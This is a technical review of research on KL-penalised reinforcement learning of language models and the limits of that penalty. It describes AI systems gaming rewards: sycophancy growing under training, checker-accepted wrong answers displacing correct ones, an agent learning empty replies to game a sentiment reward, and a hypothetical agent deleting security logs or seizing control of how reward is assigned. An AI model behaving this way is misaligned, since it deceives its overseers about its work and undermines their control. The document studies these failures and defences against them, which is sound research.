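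Agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction earned more on the remaining prompts, so the same training would increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

Responses written to support the user may also have been warmer or more confident, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect a preference for style. The reward models are also small, and Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger ones.

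A further experiment directly tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. It applied best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others. The same model also became more sycophantic after PPO training. This is weaker evidence than the best-of-N result because it compares two checkpoints and does not vary β.

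### A behaviour must occur before it can grow

The theorems describe the ideal optimum, but a real training run can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used supervised fine-tuning to make a particular film quotation more common in models' responses or to suppress it, then ran RL with a reward only for producing the exact quotation.

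| Model | Rate before RL | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, quotation suppressed | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation made more common | 14% | 98.7% |

The unmodified models differ in both size and starting rate, but the two Qwen3-1.7B runs start from the same model. In those runs, making the quotation more common beforehand was enough to turn a mostly failed run into a successful one.

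Partial credit can overcome a low starting rate. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter model solved one competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. Training raised this to 10% when only the final answer earned a reward, and to 92% when correct intermediate steps also earned rewards. The same should apply to harmful behaviours. If a checker gives partial credit for steps towards an exploit, training could produce the full exploit even if the reference model almost never does.

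More varied training may have a similar effect. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, considers reasoning aimed explicitly at getting reward, which could earn reward in many different tasks. In the model, such reasoning can start from a lower probability and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. For language models, this is only a hypothesis.

### What the path of training adds

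At the ideal optimum, correct responses and accepted errors with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model. Training by gradient steps need not preserve that ratio. Moya and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate with no KL term. They divide responses into correct (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Let q be the share of errors among accepted responses. Their Proposition 3.2 states that q grows if and only if

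(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term containing q, called the "hack bias", is never negative. Errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so common errors receive more reinforcement.

The other term is the "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. For example, an update that makes a model attend more closely to the visible tests might make correct programs more likely, but programs tailored to those tests even more likely. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, the share of errors falls.

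Moya and colleagues work out a case with one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable parameter. The log odds of an error relative to a correct response then change at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the error and the correct response, and p is their sum. Whichever is more common gains on the other, although both earn a reward of 1. Suppose training starts with 8% correct responses, 12% accepted errors and 80% rejected responses. Correct responses first become more common, reaching about 22% when the checker accepts 80% of responses. They then decline, and by the time the checker accepts 99%, only about 10% of responses are correct and 89% are errors. The average reward rises throughout.

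A KL penalty would oppose this drift, because the ideal optimum under the penalty keeps errors at 60% of accepted responses. If the starting rates were reversed, the penalty would oppose an equally strong drift towards correct responses.

In a language-model experiment without a KL penalty, wrong answers almost completely replaced correct ones. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that examined only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the checker would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying was probably easier to learn than applying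 the rules, which would favour errors even from an equal start.

Random variation in the samples can also change a policy. If rewards are random and unrelated to the response, every response has the same expected reward, so the ideal optimum is the reference model. Yet when Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 steps. A Qwen model with strong mathematical habits improved on mathematics under similar training. Clay and colleagues explain both results by the policy's own sampling, since chance rewards most reinforce the responses it already produces most often, whether they are right or wrong.

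### Behaviours the reward does not target

A behaviour can also grow when the checker makes no mistakes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study properties that become more common because they accompany high-reward responses. They compare this to selective breeding, in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. They track such traits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For one training update,

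change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is the trait's score for a response, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The averages are over responses from the policy before the update. The covariance term, selection, measures how much probability shifts towards or away from responses with the trait. The other term, transmission, measures how much the score of a given response changes. It is zero for any trait scored from the text alone, because a sycophantic response is sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it. Theorem 1 is the same identity applied to a single update from the reference model to the ideal optimum, where ω is exp(r/β)/Z.

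Their sycophancy experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The team varied how often the suggestion was right (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%) and also trained models without suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with no KL penalty. To test the models, they presented 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much the answers shifted with the suggestion.

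Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time later followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, showed almost no effect. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so copying became dominant only where it raised the chance of a correct answer. The reward was accurate in every condition, but it selected for copying when copying and correctness went together in training, and the habit persisted on test questions where they did not. The Price equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always copying.

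In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics for 20 updates with a small KL penalty (β = 0.02). They tracked internal features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components. They chose five features that correlated positively with reward before training, five that correlated negatively and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which ensured that transmission was zero.

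Features with a positive initial correlation generally became more active, and those with a negative one less active, mostly within the first five updates. Across three runs, the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98 and a regression slope of 1.02. The penalty did not stop selection, but measuring how much it slowed selection would require a matching run at β = 0.

When the team trained all the layers, selection and transmission sometimes had opposite effects. In all three runs, selection raised the average activity of one feature by about 0.10 over the first three updates, while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who looked only at the overall decline would have missed that training was favouring responses in which the feature had been active.

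The Price equation is true by algebra, which makes the close numerical agreement less surprising. The experiments mainly show that a few hundred sampled responses are enough to estimate the equation's terms. The equation also needs the probabilities after an update, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues suggest using it to audit traits throughout training, though an auditor would have to decide in advance which traits to measure.

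## How much harm fits within a small KL divergence?

A small KL divergence limits how much the policy's behaviour can change on average, but it still allows a severe change on a few prompts, or one that depends on a single decision early in a response. If the reward can take extreme values, it may increase without limit while usefulness does not improve, even when the divergence is close to zero.

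### What averaging over prompts hides

Developers usually track the divergence as one number, averaged over prompts. Suppose training raises a harmful behaviour from 0.01% to 90% on one prompt in a thousand and changes nothing elsewhere. The two-outcome formula gives the smallest divergence that this requires on an affected prompt:

0.9 · log(0.9/0.0001) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9999) = 7.96 nats

Averaged over all prompts, that is only 0.008 nats. A harmless change of style that adds 1 nat on every prompt would raise the average by about 125 times as much. Someone who compared the two runs by their average divergence would think the restyled model had changed far more.

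The objective averages rewards and penalties in the same way, so the rarity of the prompt does not help the harmful behaviour raise the objective. At β = 0.04, the penalty on an affected prompt is about 0.32, so the behaviour must earn at least 0.35 more reward than the responses it replaces. But rarity makes the change hard to detect from the average KL divergence alone, whether a person monitors that average or a controller adjusts β to hold it at a target. This change would use about 0.13% of Ziegler and colleagues' 6-nat target.

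Checking the largest divergence on any single prompt would help, but only if the sample includes an affected prompt. A random batch of 512 prompts would contain none about 60% of the time. Even when the batch does include one, a high divergence would not show whether the change was harmful.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a behaviour's probability to √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality no longer rules out any change.

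The same limit applies whatever the starting rate, which makes it loose for rare behaviours. Solving d(q ‖ p) = KL for q, the rate under the policy, gives the exact maximum:

| Rate under the reference model | Highest rate at 0.02 nats | Highest rate at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.63% | 28% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 58% |
| 20% | 28% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |

A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore keeps a very rare behaviour rare, but still allows it to become 63 times more common. Over a million prompts, that would mean about 6,300 harmful responses instead of 100.

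All these limits are relative to the reference model's rate of harm. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, a policy with zero divergence also gives one 20% of the time.

Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages over prompts, but then it limits only the average change. In the example above, an average KL divergence of 0.008 nats allows an average change of up to 6.3 percentage points. The actual average change is 0.09 points, well within the limit, even though the behaviour rises by 90 points on the affected prompts.

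### Long passages and single decisions

The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a change that affects every token of a long passage adds to the penalty at each one, while a single decision that changes the course of the response adds to it only once.

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this length effect for models that check their own work. They divide a response into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to stop or try again. If an attempt has L tokens, the penalty contains L terms for the attempt and one for the decision that follows. Assuming that the log-ratio is of similar size at every token, they conclude in Theorem 3.2 that the penalty on the attempt is about L times as large as the penalty on the decision.

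Zhao and colleagues see this as helpful, because it leaves the model freer to learn when to reject its own answer. The same freedom applies to harmful decisions. Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. If the first few words settle whether the model complies, they add about 4.5 nats to the KL divergence. After those words, the penalty compares the policy with what the reference model would write given the same opening. If the reference model would also carry on complying, the next 500 tokens add nothing.

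By contrast, a formatting habit that adds 0.02 nats per token would raise the divergence by 10 nats over the same 500 tokens. In a training log that shows divergence per token, the switch from refusal to compliance appears as about 0.009 nats.

The factor of L does not hold in general. A long passage adds little KL divergence if most of its tokens keep their old probabilities, and a single decision can add a lot if the reference model almost never makes it. Zhao and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on multiplication, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the hardest problems, the RL model was right 34% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on examples of self-correction was never right. The RL model still retried roughly 40–60% of its wrong answers on difficult problems, while the fine-tuned model almost stopped retrying. These results fit the theory, but they don't directly test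 the penalty's effect because the comparisons did not vary the KL coefficient.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The size of the reward matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with some reward functions, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high reward while its divergence shrinks towards zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

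They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true usefulness and X is the error in the reward. Their result depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. In a power law, for example, that probability might fall as 1/t³.

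Theorem 1 says that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a divergence as small as one likes. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference model earns more than t.
2. Raise that probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average reward. Keep the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged.
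3. The responses above the threshold now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward.
4. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[ (c/t)/F(t) ]. With a heavy tail, −log F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

The table applies this construction with c = 10 to two reference distributions. One has a power-law tail, F(t) = 1/t³, and the other has a light, exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t).

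| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, power law | Divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The divergence falls almost to zero with the power law, but with the exponential tail, extreme rewards become rare so quickly that making them more likely always adds about 10 nats of divergence.

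Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token at a time. One can reweight whole responses by reward, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. Theorem 2 shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its value under the reference model as the divergence goes to zero. So if usefulness is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while usefulness ends up no higher than the reference model's. None of the three theorems assumes that errors are independent of usefulness.

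A larger β does not solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses is infinite for every β. This average is the rescaling factor Z in the formula for the ideal optimum, so the formula no longer gives a policy, and the objective has no maximum.

### What the theorem does not predict

Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family among many with high reward. They think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in training, in which case usefulness might grow too. They worry more about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once extreme rewards dominate the average, they argue informally, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

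Training must also sample the extreme responses, but in the last row of the table the reference model exceeds the threshold only once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A real run would have to reach those responses gradually, through less extreme ones, or the policy would need some way to infer what earns a huge reward.

A post presenting the same results, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy would behave like the reference model nearly all the time, so the problem would be hard to notice from samples. A reader objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses, and that developers could easily spot such large rewards as outliers. One of the writers called the criticism fair, changed "impossible" to "difficult", and added that the main worry was future forms of RL whose rewards people might be unable to inspect.

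Bounded rewards avoid this problem. With the 0-or-1 rewards of RLVR, the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2), and no response can have a reward large enough to outweigh its rarity. The post also suggests capping the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a reward can distort the goal when the true values are sometimes very large. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passed the limit.

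### When errors are light-tailed

Theorem 4, by contrast, describes a case where weakening the penalty helps even though the reward contains errors. If usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, the average usefulness of the ideal optimum grows without bound as β goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and they use this kind of dependence to explain why usefulness nevertheless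 fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines the dependence between usefulness and error more closely. It models optimisation as selecting responses above a rising score threshold, without a KL penalty. When usefulness and error are jointly Gaussian (a light-tailed case) and usefulness varies more than error, stronger selection keeps raising usefulness, whatever the correlation between them. For example, if usefulness has twice the variance of the error and the two are uncorrelated, each one-point rise in the threshold eventually adds about two thirds of a point of usefulness.

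The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where large errors are most likely when usefulness is low and selection drives usefulness to its minimum. Surprisingly, usefulness falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless or harmful. The newer example shows that how quickly harm develops also depends on the link between errors and usefulness.

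### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether they resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous.

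Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the theorem's exploit, by contrast, a small divergence yields a large gain in reward. A stronger search might still find better sequences, and light-tailed rewards are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

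Measurements from 2026 are largely consistent with this picture for ordinary prompts, but they also show that reward models can make very large errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model, without a KL penalty, to find nonsense that a top-ranked reward model would score highly. The nonsense scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.4 for random tokens. This result does not establish a heavy tail, because that depends on how often a reference model would produce such text as well as on its score. An ordinary chat model would presumably produce it so rarely that a KL penalty would strongly discourage it.

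*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, the paper scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns rare responses with enormous scores, so these estimates do not show that its conditions hold, but they suggest that one tail measurement for a whole reward model may hide large differences between prompts.

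In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what can happen when rewards have heavy tails. They write that commonly used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created the heavy tail themselves by raising each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256. The change preserves the ranking of responses but makes the highest scores count far more.

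They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards with GRPO and β = 1, and used a stronger reward model only for evaluation. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. A penalty that punishes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does avoided the collapse. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail under heavy-tailed rewards in an actual training run, but not that developers' rewards usually have such tails. The evaluator was also a learned model with errors.

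### When the reference model only predicts a trusted agent

Even with an accurate reward model, the reference model would still be a problem. A language model trained on human text predicts what people would write, so it must allow for possibilities it cannot rule out. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an RL agent can exploit this uncertainty.

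Suppose a trusted person never deletes security logs, but the predictor gives deletion a 1% chance. The trusted person's divergence from the predictor is only −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, so the predictor looks accurate. A policy that deletes the logs 1% of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the trusted person. Raising the rate to 50% increases the divergence from the predictor to only 1.61 nats. A policy can therefore stay close to a good prediction of trusted behaviour while doing something the trusted person would never do.

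Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable model of the trusted person. It gives more initial weight to models with shorter programs, then updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model that fits the person's past behaviour. Construct a second model that is identical until some event that has never happened before, such as the start of the year 2040, and pursues reward from then on.
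2. The second program needs some extra code, say n bits, to recognise the event and search for actions with high reward. The predictor therefore gives it at least 2⁻ⁿ times the initial weight of the first.
3. Since the event has never happened, both models have made identical predictions so far. No amount of past data changes their relative weight.
4. An RL agent can follow the second model once the event occurs. Its total divergence from the predictor is then at most about n · log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit, however long it continues.

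If the extra code took 1,000 bits, it would add at most 693 nats of KL divergence over the agent's lifetime. That exceeds a lifetime limit of 10 or 20 nats, but over a million actions it averages less than 0.0007 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues conclude that only a fairly tight limit on lifetime divergence would prevent the agent from getting close to the maximum reward. They assume a setting where getting that close is dangerous, for example because the surest way to secure reward is to take control of how people assign it.

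More data about the trusted person helps little. As the data grows, more simple events have already occurred in it, so the simplest event that is still new becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

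The ideal predictor is impossible to compute, and real language models may not spread their uncertainty in the same way. The theorem also shows only that a reward-seeking policy exists within this KL divergence, not that a particular training method will find it. The result is best read as a warning that better prediction alone may not make a reference model safe to stay close to.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

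Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by fine-tuning an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned more reward when a separate classifier judged the student's replies more positive. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

The team first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a good coefficient. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

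With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student usually replied with an empty message too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early, and once both sides were sending empty messages, continuing the pattern added very little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

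GPT-3.5-turbo judged the unmodified teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

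By most standards, 10 nats is a large divergence, since Pinsker's inequality stops constraining anything at 2 nats. But Ziegler and colleagues used 10 nats as their target when training for positive sentiment. Cohen and colleagues point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the predictor but moved more than 10 nats away from real teachers.

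The experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify simple behaviour that a predictor does not rule out. It does not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence happened to suit this reward. Mixtral also learned from general text, not from a set of trusted teachers, so the comparison with real teachers depends on a guess about how those teachers behave.

### A more cautious reference model

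The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The pessimistic predictor keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help.

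Suppose three plausible models disagree about what the person would do next:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Equal average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 38% | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

The ordinary average assigns a 2% probability to deleting the logs, which RL could increase. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability, so any policy with a finite KL divergence from that imitator must also assign it zero.

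If the set contains the true model of the trusted person, the minimum over the set cannot exceed that person's own probability for any action. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy within 2 nats of the imitator is also within 2 nats of the person. The same limit on divergence from an ordinary predictor does not guarantee this. If the set is inclusive enough, the true model stays in it with high probability.

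Requests for help should also become rare, since their cubed probability has a finite sum over time. But nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might miss an important possibility.

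The remedy also does not distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. If "delete the logs" in the table were replaced by a new and better way to solve the problem, the minimum would still be zero, and the policy could not learn that solution without help. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to a trusted person may limit how far a system can surpass human ability. The imitator can also still allow any harmful act that the person sometimes commits.

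## What happens when the penalty is made stronger?

Without such a cautious reference model, a developer who wants more restraint can raise the coefficient of an ordinary KL penalty. In experiments, a strong KL penalty has prevented most of the broad harm that follows from bad training data. It has also reduced useful learning by a few percentage points on a familiar task, and prevented it completely on a task that contradicts the reference model's usual behavior.

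### Training on harmful data

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it later suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Emergent misalignment is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the customers' data may not look dangerous.

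Most of the study uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Only one small experiment, on school mathematics, uses RL. The supervised loss with a KL term is

loss = −log π(y | x) + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the answer in the training data and λ plays the role of β. The KL term compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the training examples, whereas an RL penalty uses responses that the policy writes itself.

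The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets: insecure Python code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. The team then asked the models 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

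On the 7B model, a KL term with λ = 0.1 cut this broad misalignment from 25.3% to 2.2% after training on legal data, and from 19.8% to 1.6% after training on medical data. The reduction was at least 90% on all four datasets. Incoherent answers fell from 11–23% to about 2% or less. On the 32B model, broad misalignment fell from 41% to 6% with legal data and from 35% to 2.5% with medical data.

The evaluation also included 30 held-out questions from each training domain. On these questions, higher misalignment was better because it shows how well the model learned what the data taught. A defence that blocks this narrow learning might also stop a customer from teaching the model something unusual but legitimate. The KL term reduced narrow misalignment in the 7B model from 22.7% to 8.7% on legal data and from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical data.

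Further runs on the 7B model varied λ. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| λ | Legal: broad | Legal: narrow | Medical: broad | Medical: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The legal result at λ = 0.1 is 3.0% here and 2.2% in the main comparison, so small differences between these scores may be noise. On medical data, λ = 0.03 halved broad misalignment without reducing narrow learning. On code, the same setting cut broad misalignment by 87% and left narrow misalignment almost unchanged. On legal data, however, every setting that removed most of the broad misalignment also removed more than half of the narrow learning. At λ = 0.3 and above, the models learned little from any of the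 four datasets.

Broad misalignment fell further than narrow misalignment, although the KL term did not measure harm. This is probably because only the narrow behaviour lowers the training loss, so the penalty can suppress harmful answers to unrelated questions without raising that loss.

The KL term also never measured the model's answers to those questions, so it must have worked indirectly, perhaps by limiting an internal change that both behaviours share. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's parameters than narrow misalignment does. Soligo and colleagues also found that after training with the penalty, a little further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread.

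### When the task contradicts old habits

Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems with redefined operators to test how the KL term affects harmless learning. In one version, plus means times and times means plus, so "4 + 2" equals 8. In the hardest version, each of the four operators takes the meaning of the next in a cycle.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7B model's scores on the three altered versions from 0–1% to 30–38%. With the KL term, the scores stayed at 0–1%, with no measurable learning. On problems with the usual operators, the KL run scored 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning and 41% for the original model, so the term did no harm where the model's existing behavior was correct.

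The result was different for questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero on this task too. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL term raised it to 44.6%.

The difference probably arises because the original model gave the correct answers much less probability in the arithmetic task than in the Faroese one. Starting accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was close to zero on both tasks. A model trained on ordinary arithmetic gives 6 almost all the probability as the answer to "4 + 2", and gives 8, the correct answer in this task, almost none. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from the passage. The original model could already copy from a text, so it may have given the right words a fair probability and still failed the test, which requires an exact match.

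A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correct next token has probability p under the reference model, and fine-tuning can choose any new probability q. The loss is −log q + λ · d(q ‖ p), with d the two-outcome divergence used earlier, and it is smallest when

1/q = λ · ( log[ q/(1 − q) ] − log[ p/(1 − p) ] )

At λ = 0.1, a token that starts at 10% probability would reach 99.96%, but one that starts at one in a million would reach only 69%. An answer that needs six such unlikely tokens would be fully correct about 10% of the time. The measured scores were even lower than that. The starting probabilities may have been smaller than one in a million, and a single pass through the data may have been too short to reach the best trade-off. Measuring the original model's probabilities for the correct answers on both tasks would test this explanation.

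Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much a KL term would hinder real tasks. They warn that a provider who used one by default might disappoint customers with unusual data.

### The RL result

For the RL experiment, Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They tested it on 100 others and averaged over three random seeds. The original model got 66.3% right.

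| β | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1 | 61.3% |

The three-point loss at β = 0.1 is about as large as the variation between seeds. It also fits the explanation above, because the model could already solve most of the problems. Raising the success rate on a problem from 66% to 91% requires a divergence of only 0.16 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.016 at β = 0.1.

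At β = 1, the trained model did slightly worse than the original. The reward covered formatting as well as accuracy, so the model could have given up some accuracy for better formatting, but its average reward fell too, from 6.5 to 6.0 out of a possible 9.5. Perfect optimization could not lower the average reward, because leaving the reference model unchanged would score higher on the objective. The decline must therefore come from imperfect training or noise in the test. A coefficient of 1 also stopped all improvement in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run.

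This experiment measured only how well the model learned mathematics. The evidence that a KL term prevents emergent misalignment comes entirely from the supervised runs.

### Other ways to restrain the same training

Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL term with four other kinds of defence:

- **Feature-space distance** adds a penalty on the squared distance between the original and trained models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
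- **Persona-vector steering** adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The direction is the average difference between activations under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. Since the added vector already supplies the trait, the training data put less pressure on the weights to acquire it.
- **Inoculation prompting** works in a similar way through text. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant, so the model can link the bad answers to that instruction. The instruction is absent in normal use.
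- **Interleaved safety data** mixes harmless examples into the training data. The simplest version picks them at random from a general instruction dataset.

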